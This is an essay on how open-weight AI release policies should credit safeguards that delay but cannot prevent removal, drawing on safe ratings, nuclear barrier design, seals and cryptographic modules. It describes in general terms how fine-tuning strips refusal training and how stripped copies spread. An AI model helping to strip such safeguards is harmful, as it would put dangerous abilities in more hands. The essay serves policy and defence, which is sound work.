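# How release policies should credit AI safeguards that delay removal but do not prevent it

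## Open-weight models and the safeguards built into them

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A large model has billions of them. During training, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model, and a program adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. The trained weights are saved as a set of files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers or on rented ones.

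Many people know AI only through hosted models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, users send requests over the internet, and the developer can watch the traffic and change the protections at any time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a range of release options, from models nobody outside the company can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights and then releases that include the training data and code. Only releases that include the data and code are open source in the usual sense. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard guest lecture (Lambert, 2026), gives a timeline of open-weight models from Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.AI released in the summer of 2026.

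Developers have good reasons to publish weights. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and publication lets universities, small firms and poorer countries build on the result. A clinic can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. Outside researchers can examine the model directly for flaws. Bengio and colleagues write that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is too weak to be dangerous. The decision is harder for models strong enough to help someone make a weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack.

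### Fine-tuning, and why release is permanent

Fine-tuning adapts a finished model to a task by training it further on additional data. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts, and a university might fine-tune one to handle a minority language. Much as in the original training, the model processes examples in batches, and a program slightly adjusts the weights after each batch. Each adjustment is called a step. The same procedure can train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and researchers often state the strength of such an attack as a number of steps. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose sometimes weakens a model's protections, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI.

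Nobody can recall weights once they are public. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

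Websites that host model files can take a model down, which deters many casual users, but people who already have a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (2025), in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, still considers withdrawal useful because it slows the spread. Similarly, if the developer devises a better safeguard later, it protects only those who choose to install the new version, and an attacker will keep the old one.

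A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the AI company Thinking Machines (2026) argues from this that a model withheld today may become less risky to open as the world changes. Some developers widen access in steps, a practice called staged release. According to Tse and colleagues, for example, Z.AI first had vetted security partners evaluate GLM-5.3, then widened access through a hosted service, and released the full weights only after the safety evaluations were complete.

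### Safeguards on the server and safeguards in the weights

The developer of a hosted model can add protections outside the model. One program screens requests, another checks answers, staff look for patterns of abuse and close accounts, and some services require customers to prove who they are. A person who downloads the weights gets none of this by default. Developers sometimes publish a filter alongside an open-weight model, but the user decides whether to run it, and disabling it is trivial, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute believes such add-ons still help against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

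A built-in safeguard is part of the model's weights, so every copy includes it. An attacker has to change the model to remove it. Removal here means any change after release that restores what the safeguard blocks, either a dangerous ability or the willingness to use it. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort that removal takes.

The most familiar built-in safeguard is trained refusal. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples of dangerous requests and suitable refusals, or rewards it for the answers that human raters prefer, until it declines such requests without an outside filter. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but does not remove that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work that likened the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" on top of abilities that persist underneath. More fine-tuning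 can undo the refusal training, and in tests a handful of steps has often been enough.

Other safeguards limit what the model knows. A developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns a dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues did this for weapons-related biology in models with 6.9 billion parameters. A program flagged every document that contained listed terms, such as "pathogen", and in the fuller version of the method a small language model then reviewed the flagged documents and discarded those that were really about the subject. The filtering took less than one per cent of the computing power used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated fields. An attacker who wants to restore the ability must teach it to the model, which takes suitable data as well as computing power. However, a filtered model can still use a textbook or a search result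 that the user supplies. Casper and colleagues consider filtering promising for whole scientific fields but not for simpler tendencies such as toxic language, and they leave open whether it can work for hacking, where attack and defence require much the same skills. A developer can also try to remove knowledge that a model has already learned, which researchers call unlearning, but Tse and colleagues warn that this tends to obscure the knowledge more than erase it.

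A model with no dangerous knowledge in it can still acquire that knowledge quickly. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by constructing a case in which two standard measures of how much harmful information a model holds both equal zero, yet the harmful ability returns after a single training step. The case is artificial, and real filtered models may not behave like it. But a developer who wants to promise slow recovery has to show something about how an attack would progress, not only that the information was absent at release.

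Developers can also train a model against the attack. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method of this kind with the name TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. The training program repeatedly plays the attacker: it fine-tunes a copy of the current weights on dangerous material, measures how far the attack got, and then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would get less far. In slightly simplified notation, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

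λ₁ × (average over simulated attacks of L_tamper(attack(θ))) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after an attack, L_tamper is large when the attack has succeeded, L_retain is large when the model has lost useful abilities, and the two λs set the balance between these losses. The choice of L_tamper mattered a great deal. With one version, the model learned to foil only the first few steps of an attack, and the simulated attacker quickly recovered. With another, which rewarded the model for staying as uncertain as possible about the dangerous subject, the resistance lasted throughout the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance only against an attacker limited to, for instance, 500 steps of fine-tuning. They exclude attackers willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because such attackers could train a model without safeguards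 from scratch.

That limits what any built-in safeguard can achieve, and the practical limit is probably much lower. Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous".

### What "delay" can mean

A developer who cannot prevent removal can still offer delay, but people use that word for quantities that need not move together.

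Delay sometimes means the effort one attacker needs to remove a safeguard. Testers may report this effort in steps, hours, money, skill or data, and these units do not convert neatly. Casper and colleagues point out that a model may withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning, yet those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. An effort figure therefore means little without the attack budget, which is the time, money, computing power, skill and data that the test allowed. The effort needed also depends on who is attacking. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. A safeguard that delays a professional team for a month might stop an ordinary user altogether.

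Delay can also mean the calendar time until first public removal, when a copy without the safeguard becomes available to everyone. After that, everybody else needs roughly the effort of a download. Tse and colleagues' main reason for not considering each group of attackers in isolation is that one capable team can strip the safeguard and publish the result for people who could never have done it themselves. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an explainer for people in policy, reports that free copies like this already exist for current models. Calendar time can be longer or shorter than the effort figure suggests. A team that needs a month of work may begin on the day of release, a year later, or never, and it may keep the result to itself. A better-equipped team may need only a week.

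A safeguard's value also depends on how long it takes for a substitute to appear, meaning another available model with the same dangerous ability and no effective safeguard. Once a substitute exists, the first model's safeguard prevents little misuse, even if it is still intact. For a sense of scale, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* gives the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten. That estimate covers the lag behind closed models in one field, so the wait for a substitute for a particular open-weight model could well be different.

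A safeguard keeps an ability out of general circulation until someone publishes a copy of the model without the safeguard or a substitute with the same ability becomes available, whichever comes first. If the copy appears after three months and the substitute after six, the safeguard has delayed general access by three months. If the substitute instead arrives after two months, the delay is two months. An attacker who privately removes the safeguard before then gets the ability sooner.

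### Whether a month should count

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model that has a safeguard against helping people make biological weapons. Without the safeguard, the model could guide a person with little training through the process, and everyone involved agrees that this would be too dangerous. The developer gives the weights to a skilled, well-funded team and asks them to remove the safeguard, which takes them a month. Should that delay affect whether the developer publishes the weights?

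The month measures effort for that team and budget. It doesn't determine when the first public removal will happen or when a substitute will arrive, so the decision-maker has to estimate both dates.

A little notation makes the possible answers easy to compare. Let R₁ be the marginal risk of releasing the model without its safeguard, that is, the risk the release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Let R₀ be the marginal risk if the safeguard held for ever. The decision-maker assesses the risk as

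R₁ − c × (R₁ − R₀)

where c is a number between 0 and 1. The amount subtracted is the credit that the safeguard earns. In the example R₁ lies above the level of risk that the decision-maker will accept and R₀ lies below it, so the decision turns on c.

A policy that gives no credit sets c at 0 and judges the model as though it had no safeguard, so the weights stay private. This can be defended on the grounds that publication is permanent and the delay lasts only a month, and that one team that removes the safeguard can share the result with everyone else. Tse and colleagues come close to this position when they ask developers to assess the ability that a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, instead of the model as released.

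Full credit sets c at 1. The decision-maker judges the model as it leaves the developer, and the developer releases the weights. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a safeguard. The protections around hosted models also sometimes fail, but few people would consider them worthless for that reason.

Partial credit puts c somewhere in between, so someone has to decide where. The month's delay might count against a lone amateur but not against a state laboratory. It might count for more if defenders can use the time, and for less if a substitute is only weeks away. If the credit lowers the assessed risk to an acceptable level, the developer publishes. If it doesn't, it might still affect the form of the release, such as how long the model stays on the developer's servers before the weights become public.

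## How safes, locks and barriers are rated by the delay they impose

Anyone who buys safes would recognize a month of resistance as the kind of figure used to rate them. Enough drilling will open any safe, so test laboratories rate safes by how long a skilled crew with particular tools needs to get in. Insurers and governments then decide how much they will entrust to a safe with each rating.

### American ratings in minutes

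Underwriters Laboratories' *Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), the current American standard, names each class of safe after its test. "TL" stands for tools, "TR" for torches, and the number gives the minutes. A TL-15 safe has withstood tools for 15 minutes and a TL-30 safe for 30, in both cases on the door and front face only. "X6" means that the testers may attack any of the six sides, so a TRTL-30X6 safe has withstood 30 minutes of tools and torches from every direction. The two longest tests listed in UL (2009) last an hour. The TRTL-60X6 test uses tools and torches, and the TXTL-60X6 test adds explosives.

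These minutes are net working time, counted only while a tool is attacking the safe. The clock stops while testers change a broken drill bit, for example, according to *Truth About TL Ratings Commercial Security Safes*, a guide from the retailer Dean Safe. Such interruptions would take up a real burglar's time too, so breaking into a TL-15 safe would probably take much longer than 15 minutes.

The same guide lists the tools for the TL tests, which include ordinary hand tools, lock-picking tools, portable electric tools, carbide drills, abrasive cutting wheels, power saws and devices that apply pressure. Another retailer's page, Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, defines a successful entry for both TL-15 and TL-30 as opening the door or cutting a six-square-inch hole through the door or front face. Such a hole is about six centimetres across, large enough for a hand tool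 or a bundle of notes.

The 15 minutes in a TL-15 rating apply only to the safe's door. The body isn't attacked in the test but must meet a minimum specification, with walls equivalent to at least an inch of steel, according to Safe and Vault Store's *Burglary Ratings*. That may well be adequate, but a buyer who expects a burglar to attack the safe from behind has no tested time to rely on.

Two home gun safes can be rated for the same number of minutes but offer different protection. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes three rating levels. At the first, one technician attacks the safe for five minutes with common hand tools. At the second, two technicians with stronger tools, such as carbide drills, have ten minutes to try to make a six-square-inch opening. The third level also lasts ten minutes, but the technicians have the most advanced tools, and any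 opening must stay below two square inches.

### European resistance units

The European standard EN 1143-1 combines the tools used in a break-in and the minutes it takes into a single score. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) contains the full 2012 edition of the standard, with some national additions.

The testers study the maker's drawings, examine the safe and may try out attacks before the test. They then choose the tools and plan of attack they expect to give the lowest score. The sample must have any optional features the maker offers that could weaken the safe, while extras that could strengthen it, such as a time lock, must be off. No more than two people may work on the safe at once. A timekeeper starts the clock when a tool touches the safe and stops it when the contact ends. The measured time includes freeing a stuck drill but not clearing away debris.

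The standard has two definitions of success. For partial access, the testers must make a hole that lets a block of a set size through, for instance a cylinder 125 millimetres across. For complete access they need a hole of roughly 350 millimetres, or they must remove the door or open it at least 300 millimetres wide. The score for each attack, in resistance units, is

V = (t × c) + B

where t is the total working time in minutes, c is the tool coefficient and B is the sum of the basic values of all the tools in the attack.

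The tool coefficient is higher for tools that make more noise, smoke or fumes. It runs from 5 units a minute for small hand tools to 15 for the heaviest equipment allowed in safe tests, and up to 35 in strongroom tests. The reasoning is that a loud tool makes discovery more likely, so a safe that forces a burglar to use one gives better protection for each minute it holds. If testers use several tools, the highest coefficient applies to the whole attack, including the minutes spent with a quiet one.

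The basic value is a fixed number of units assigned to each tool for the difficulty of obtaining it, bringing it to the site and operating it, including the knowledge required. A small screwdriver has a basic value of 0, and a large electric hammer has a basic value of 25.

Suppose that two testers attack a safe with that hammer, which has a coefficient of 10, and a chisel bit with a basic value of 4. They achieve partial access after 6 minutes of working time:

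(6 × 10) + 25 + 4 = 89 resistance units

They then start again on an undamaged part of the safe and need 10 minutes for complete access:

(10 × 10) + 25 + 4 = 129 resistance units

Grade III requires at least 80 units for partial access and 120 for complete access, while grade IV requires at least 120 and 180. This safe therefore belongs in grade III, provided that no other attack produces a lower score and that the lock and anchoring meet the grade's requirements.

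| Grade | Partial access (resistance units) | Complete access (resistance units) | UK insurance rating (thousand euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| I | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| II | 50 | 80 | 26 |
| III | 80 | 120 | 51 |
| IV | 120 | 180 | 88 |
| V | 180 | 270 | 146 |
| VI | 270 | 400 | 219 |

Converting a grade back into minutes requires knowing which tools were used. For example, 120 units correspond to about 9 minutes of work with the hammer and chisel bit, but 24 minutes with small hand tools that have a coefficient of 5 and no basic value. According to the introduction to the standard, the results also depend on the skill of the testing team, and real burglaries are likely to take considerably longer than the test because burglars work in worse conditions and may not have the right tools.

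### From a grade to an insured sum

The last column of the table comes from an annex that Standards Malaysia added to the European text. It gives the UK insurance rating for each grade, as a benchmark for the value an owner should keep in the safe. The annex prints the sums without their thousands. An owner with €80,000 in cash and jewellery would look for grade IV, and one with €20,000 would look for grade II, but the owner still has to agree the sum with the insurer. According to the annex, international banks and high-end jewellers generally need grade V.

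American insurers use ratings similarly. *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, from the dealer American Security Safes, notes that they may require a TL-rated safe before offering certain levels of cover. In both countries, insurers know that a burglar could open the safe, and they use the rating to limit how much they stand to lose if that happens.

The insured sums rise faster than the resistance. Between grade 0 and grade VI, the resistance required against complete access grows about 13-fold and the sum about 24-fold. The sum has its largest proportional increase at grade III, where it nearly doubles while the required resistance rises by half. Grade III is also the lowest grade at which the maker has to provide for a cable to an alarm system. The annex doesn't connect the two, and the match may be a coincidence, but it would make sense for an insurer to cover a larger sum if an alarm will alert somebody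 before the burglary is over.

### Separate times for forced, covert and surreptitious entry

The US government stores secret papers in steel containers whose ratings give separate times for different kinds of entry. *Filing Cabinet, Security, Maps and Plans, General Filing, and Storage* (2001), a specification from the General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the federal government, defines three kinds. Forced entry leaves evidence that anyone would notice in normal use of the cabinet. Covert entry leaves damage that the intruder has repaired well enough to deceive the user but not a qualified inspector. Surreptitious entry leaves no evidence that even the inspector would detect. An intruder might manage it by working out the combination at the dial or by taking radiographs of the lock.

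The General Services Administration's *GSA-Approved Security Container and Vault Door Program* (2026) gives the current requirements:

| Class | Typical contents | Forced entry | Covert entry | Surreptitious entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Sensitive items such as funds and drugs; also classified papers | 10 man-minutes | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |
| 5W | Weapons | 10 man-minutes | No time given | No time given |
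| 6 | Classified papers | No requirement | 30 man-minutes | 20 man-hours |

A man-minute is one person's work for one minute, so two testers use up ten of them in five minutes.

A class 6 cabinet can hold top secret papers even though it offers no protection against forced entry. The guide doesn't explain the choice, but a likely reason is that an agency that finds a cabinet smashed knows which secrets it has lost and can change its codes or plans. It can't do this if a spy copies the papers without leaving a trace. With weapons, the theft itself is the danger, whether or not anyone notices. Class 5 cabinets must resist forced entry, but the government requires 120 times as much resistance to entry that leaves no trace.

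The testing rules are stricter than UL's in several ways. The clock starts when the testers pick up their equipment to approach the cabinet, and it keeps running while they change or repair tools. It stops only for safety precautions and rest. A gap of any size counts as entry if the testers could extract material through it. They can study the design beforehand and try as many methods as they like. For forced entry they may use only unpowered tools, but for surreptitious entry they may use any equipment, up to a total of 150 pounds per attempt.

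A container can also lose its approval. Under the 2001 specification, the government keeps testing cabinets after approving them. If anyone develops a technique that defeats a model within the rules, the General Services Administration takes it off the approved list until the maker has modified it and it has passed again. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to GSA approved Security Containers* records that one manufacturer, Fedsafes, was removed in 2017 after repeated inconsistent results in periodic re-evaluations. Cabinets it had already sold kept their approval. Older containers with black approval labels are losing approval on a separate timetable. Three of the old classes lost it in October 2024 or October 2025, and the remaining black-label filing cabinets will follow in October 2028 and vault doors in 2035. When a container's approval ends, an agency can move its papers to a newer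 one.

### Timely detection

Compensation after a theft of nuclear material is of little use, so the site's operator has to stop intruders before they finish. Engineers therefore plan alarms, barriers and guards together, and credit a barrier for the time it gives the guards. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides for research reactors, lists the principle as "delay after detection".

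According to O'Reilly's *Access Delay*, a chapter of the textbook *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, a site needs barriers because it usually can't afford to post guards at everything worth protecting. The barriers delay intruders until an adequate force arrives. Before the guards set out, an operator also has to look at the alarm and the video and judge whether the threat is real. Sandia (2024), a slide deck from the American nuclear weapons laboratory, treats this step as a separate part of the system.

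Let D be the number of minutes that a barrier holds, a the number of minutes into the attack at which the alarm sounds, and r the guards' response time, including the operator's check. The guards arrive in time only if

D − a > r

If a barrier holds for 10 minutes and guards need 7 minutes to arrive, the alarm has to sound within the first 3 minutes for them to get there in time. If it sounds as soon as the intruders touch the barrier, the guards arrive with 3 minutes to spare. If it sounds after 4 minutes, they arrive a minute too late, even though the barrier is just as strong.

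Without an alarm, the guards never leave their post, and the intruders get through after 10 minutes. Making the barrier ten times as strong would delay the intruders longer, but it would help only if someone happened to notice the attack before they got through. A watchman on a regular round might do so, in which case he would be serving as the alarm.

Real sites have several barriers, and the position of the first working sensor determines how many of them count. In a worked example in the US defence building criteria, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), an intruder climbs a fence, crosses open ground, breaks into a building, gets through a hardened inner door in 2 to 4 minutes and then works in the room for 3 minutes, taking 8 minutes 39 seconds in total. With a sensor on the fence, nearly all of that time is available to the guards, and a force 7 minutes away would arrive before the intruder had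 finished. If the only working sensor is the motion detector in the inner room, the guards have just 3 minutes, although the intruder's total time is the same. The American military handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A* applies the same rule to whole buildings. Designers add up the time at each barrier and the time needed to move between them, starting from the first point of detection, and the total should equal the guards' response time.

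Analysts also allow for guards who arrive in time but lose the fight. They usually take the effectiveness of a system to be

P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

where the first term is the probability that the guards reach the intruders in time and the second is the probability that they then stop them. Without any detection the first term is zero, so the product is zero as well, however good the guards and the barrier are.

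A barrier without an alarm might still deter some people. Slides from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) describe deterrence as a separate strategy, in which the operator makes the site look too difficult to attack. According to the slides, however, deterrence is hard to measure and some adversaries can't be deterred. For critical assets, the slides recommend designing to defeat the adversary, which takes detection, delay and response.

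### What carries over to model weights

Ratings for open-weight models can be stated in almost the same way. A safe rating specifies the people, their tools, the time they had and the result that would have counted as entry. A tamper-resistance claim could likewise state that two engineers with one rented machine, published methods and a certain set of training data worked for 30 hours without restoring the model's dangerous ability beyond a given test score. Tamirisa and colleagues' claim for TAR is already a rating of this kind because it specifies a limit on fine-tuning steps, though it gives little information about hours or skill. A number of steps is rather like net working time, since it measures only part of the attack and excludes preparation and failed attempts.

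Other practices from testing safes would transfer too. Testers should begin with the attack they expect to be easiest and report which attacks nobody tried, because a model that withstands fine-tuning may be untested against other methods, just as the back of a TL-15 safe is untested. The European distinction between partial and complete access would suit a model that recovers some of a dangerous ability quickly and the rest slowly. A rating should also lapse when someone discovers a better method, although withdrawing it would protect much less than it does for a filing cabinet, whose owner can move the papers elsewhere. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the weights after release.

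Only part of the European formula applies to AI safeguards. The basic value reflects the difficulty of obtaining equipment and knowing how to use it, and an attacker who wants to modify a model faces similar difficulties with computing power, data and expertise. The tool coefficient accounts for the chance that noise and smoke might bring somebody to the scene. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on a private computer gives the developer no comparable warning. A longer attack still costs the attacker more, but the extra hours don't increase the risk of discovery in the way that extra minutes with an electric hammer do.

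Timely detection has no equivalent for a downloadable model. The developer doesn't know when an attack begins and couldn't interrupt it even if it did. The first sign might be a modified copy on a public website, after the safeguard has already been removed. If someone spends ten hours trying to get past a hosted model's refusals, the developer can see the requests and cut them off. The same refusal training can therefore deserve considerable credit in a hosted model and very little in a downloadable one.

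Of the government's figures, those for surreptitious entry are the closest match to safeguard removal, because removal leaves the developer with nothing to inspect. But even the 20 man-hours for a class 5 cabinet is based on an intruder who has to get into a building, bring no more than 150 pounds of equipment and leave before anyone returns. People who download weights face none of those limits and can work for months. A burglar who damages a safe and fails has usually lost the only chance, but someone with downloaded weights can start again from a clean copy if an attempt ruins the model, or run several attempts at once.

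A delay measured in testing is a more cautious estimate for a safe than for an open-weight model. People testing a safe have the drawings, good light and the right tools, so real burglaries will probably take longer. People attacking an open-weight model have everything the testers had, including the complete weights and any published methods, and they may have more time. If a safeguard withstood 30 hours of testing, someone with a better idea might still remove it in 20. Many attackers will be less capable than the testers, but they can wait for someone else to publish a copy with the safeguard removed.

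Insurance is a more hopeful comparison, because insurers give a safe partial credit for delaying a thief, without assuming it will hold forever, by limiting what is kept inside. A release policy might similarly accept a modest safeguard on a model that could do only modest harm, and require far more for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. But an insurer knows the most it can lose and can pay the owner back. Nobody can set such a limit on the harm from a public model, and most of the people who would suffer it have no part in the decision.

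A decision-maker who applied the nuclear rule strictly would set c at 0 for any safeguard in downloadable weights, because no guards are coming to stop the attacker. Credit would be justified only if some attackers gave up because the work was too hard, a form of deterrence that Oak Ridge regards as difficult to measure, or if defences improved during the delay, whether or not anyone knew that an attack had started.

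## Seals and tamper evidence, and why they need an inspector

A developer that can't interrupt an attack on weights it has published might still want to learn afterwards that the attack succeeded. In physical security, seals serve this purpose. Customs officers fix numbered seals to freight containers, and electricity companies fix them to meters. Some seals are just a plastic strap or a paper sticker, which anyone could cut or tear in seconds.

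A seal is meant to record entry, not to resist it as a lock does, as Johnston (2005) explains in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*. Somebody has to inspect the seal, recognise the signs of tampering and respond. Johnston says that an intruder has "defeated" a seal only by removing it and resealing the container, with the original or a counterfeit, without being detected. Cutting the seal off doesn't count, because the next inspector will see that it is broken or missing. But if nobody is going to inspect the seal, the intruder can simply cut it off.

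### How quickly seals fail

Roger Johnston ran the Vulnerability Assessment Team at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and later a team of the same name at Argonne National Laboratory. In an early study, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, Johnston and Garcia examined 94 seals and learned how to defeat all of them. The team later studied 244 designs in detail, from simple mechanical seals to electronic ones, whose prices varied by a factor of 10,000. According to slides from a 2010 talk at the hacker convention ShmooCon, over half of these were used for critical applications, and 19 per cent played a role in nuclear safeguards.

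The team defeated every one with tools and methods available to almost anyone, as Johnston (2006), in *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals*, reports. For the fastest attack on each seal, the results were:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time to carry out the attack | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of repeating it on another seal of the same design | 62 cents | 9 cents |
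| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The attack times are for one person who has practised the method, and learning to do it well often took much longer than devising it, so a thief would need much more than 43 seconds for a first attempt. But the thief has to prepare only once, and each further seal costs a few cents.

The evidence for these defeats varies in strength. The team developed 393 attacks and proved 7 per cent of them in blind or double-blind tests on the people who used or inspected the seals. For another 7 per cent, users or inspectors examined attacked seals less formally and missed the tampering. For just over half, the team showed or described the attack to users, who agreed that it would work. For the remaining third, no user was available, so the team relied on its own judgement. Johnston notes that clients rarely pay for rigorous testing, and he considers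 extreme realism unnecessary when an attack is simple, quick and cheap. That seems fair for most of these attacks, though some might have failed against an alert inspector.

Price had little effect on how long a seal took to defeat. The correlation was only 0.10, and each extra dollar added 0.3 seconds on average. Better procedures looked much more promising. Johnston found simple, inexpensive countermeasures to 60 per cent of the attacks, and these more often involved changing how people installed and inspected the seal than changing the seal itself. Inspectors need to know which attacks are likely, handle samples of attacked seals and practise spotting them.

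An attacker may not need to touch the seal. Johnston's catalogue of at least 105 types of attack includes altering the record of serial numbers, interfering with the electronic reader and obtaining a duplicate from the factory. He concludes that defeating a seal is mainly a matter of fooling people. DC Velocity's *It's in the way that you use it* reprints his team's list of common myths, including the beliefs that seals have no value because all of them can fail and that an electronic reader makes manual inspection unnecessary.

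Johnston's own designs try to leave an intruder no evidence to hide. An ordinary seal has to store a sign of tampering until the inspection, which gives the intruder time to erase it or fit a fresh seal. An "anti-evidence" seal instead stores secret information showing that the container is unopened, and destroys it when somebody opens the container. One prototype generates a code that changes over time. It displays the code only when the container is opened, and erases all future codes so that an intruder can't restore them. The inspector has to report the code, so the design also exposes anyone who claims to have checked a seal without doing so.

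### From visible tampering to erased keys

Computer security engineers use a similar idea to protect cryptographic keys, the secret numbers used to encrypt and decrypt data. A cryptographic module is the equipment or software that holds the keys and performs the encryption, such as the secure box in which a bank keeps the keys for its payments. The American standard for these modules is FIPS 140-3, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019). Its detailed requirements come from an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Security requirements for cryptographic modules* (2012), which now has a newer edition, ISO/IEC (2025).

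Both editions define four levels of security, so that buyers can match the level to the sensitivity of their data and the place where the module will operate. Independent laboratories test modules against the level that the maker claims. The table below gives the physical requirements, as summarized in a guide from the chip maker AMD, *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), and a chart from the testing company atsec (2019).

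| Level | Physical protection | What it doesn't promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Any sign that someone has opened the module |
| 2 | An opaque cover, with seals or other features that show tampering | Any reaction during the attack; the owner has to look for the damage |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with circuits that erase unprotected keys when someone tampers with a removable cover or door | Erasure if the attacker gets in through another part of the enclosure |
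| 4 | Detection and erasure around the entire enclosure, with protection against induced faults | Certainty that every attack will trigger the erasure |

At level 2, protection depends on an inspector, as it does with a seal on a freight container. An attacker who breaks the cover can still reach the keys, and the owner can replace them only after noticing the damage. Under NIST's *CMVP Security Policy Requirements* (2023), the maker must therefore specify what the operator has to do to keep the module secure, such as inspecting the seals periodically. NIST's template, *FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy*, has columns for how often to inspect and what to look for. The maker also uses it to state who is responsible for securing unused seals. This makes sense because an intruder with a genuine spare could replace the broken seal.

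At levels 3 and 4, the module itself detects the intrusion and erases the keys, a step called zeroisation, so protection no longer depends on somebody noticing in time. An early draft of the standard, NIST (2009), describes level 4 as useful in physically unprotected places and says that penetration from any direction has "a high probability of being detected". Attackers may also try to make a chip malfunction by pushing its voltage or temperature outside the normal range. At level 3 the maker may either build in protection against this or show by testing that the module stays secure, while level 4 requires the protection.

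Erasure keeps the keys from an attacker, but the owner loses them too and needs a backup or a way to issue new ones. It also can't undo a theft that the sensors missed. NIST warns that meeting the standard doesn't by itself make a module secure, and that the operator is still responsible for deciding whether the protection is sufficient.

### Why a downloaded copy shows nothing

A smuggler who opens a sealed container has to reseal it convincingly because an inspector will check it. But someone who removes a safeguard from downloaded weights works on a private copy and never has to submit it for inspection. The developer's own files don't change, so checking them can't reveal whether altered copies exist elsewhere.

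Detecting a change in a file is easy if you have the file. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and finding two different files that give the same string is practically impossible. A developer can publish the hash of its weights so that users can compare it with the hash of their own copy. A digital signature from the developer also lets users confirm who issued the file. These checks help a hospital make sure that nobody has altered a model on its way from the developer. They don't hinder an attacker, who already knows that the copy is altered and has no reason to present it as the original.

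Active erasure doesn't work for weights either. A level 4 module can protect a key by destroying it because the attacker doesn't have another copy. If weights erased themselves under attack, the attacker could download them again. The attacker also controls the computer that would have to carry out the erasure. In NIST's 2009 draft, a software-only module could reach at most level 2 overall, and weights are only files, without even a program to monitor them.

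NIST describes the main goal of an effective security system as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. A thief who breaks into one bank's module gets that bank's keys and has to start again on the next. But a person who removes a safeguard from a public model can share the result with everyone, so the work may be worthwhile even if it costs far more than any single user would pay.

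Evidence of tampering is easier to get when the computer's owner is willing to check for it. The 2025 edition of the international standard defines attestation, in which a module supplies a verifiable record of its components, such as hashes of its software. A cloud company could in principle ask customers who run powerful models on its machines for similar records, and look for altered weights. But the check would have to distinguish harmful changes from ordinary fine-tuning, and it would miss anyone using their own equipment.

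### Looking for altered copies in public

The developer has a better chance of finding copies that people publish. Searching for them may reveal the first public removal, but not removals that people keep private.

The simplest method is to watch the websites that host models. A monitor can search new uploads for the model's name, read their descriptions and test suspicious copies to see whether the safeguard still works. Testing is necessary because an uploader might advertise a model as unrestricted when it still refuses most dangerous requests, or might have damaged it so badly that its answers are useless. If the test confirms that the safeguard is gone, the site could remove the copy, which would at least slow its spread. But the monitor will miss files that people exchange privately or post on sites it doesn't search.

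Uploaders may rename a model, so monitors can also look for a fingerprint, a feature that identifies the original model even after someone has modified it. The fingerprint might be a pattern in the weights. Fine-tuning makes small adjustments, so a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred steps will probably still closely resemble the original. The fingerprint might also be an unusual answer that the developer trained the model to give to a secret question, which would let a monitor identify the model behind an online service without seeing its weights. A match could support a complaint under the model's licence or help investigators trace a tool used in a crime.

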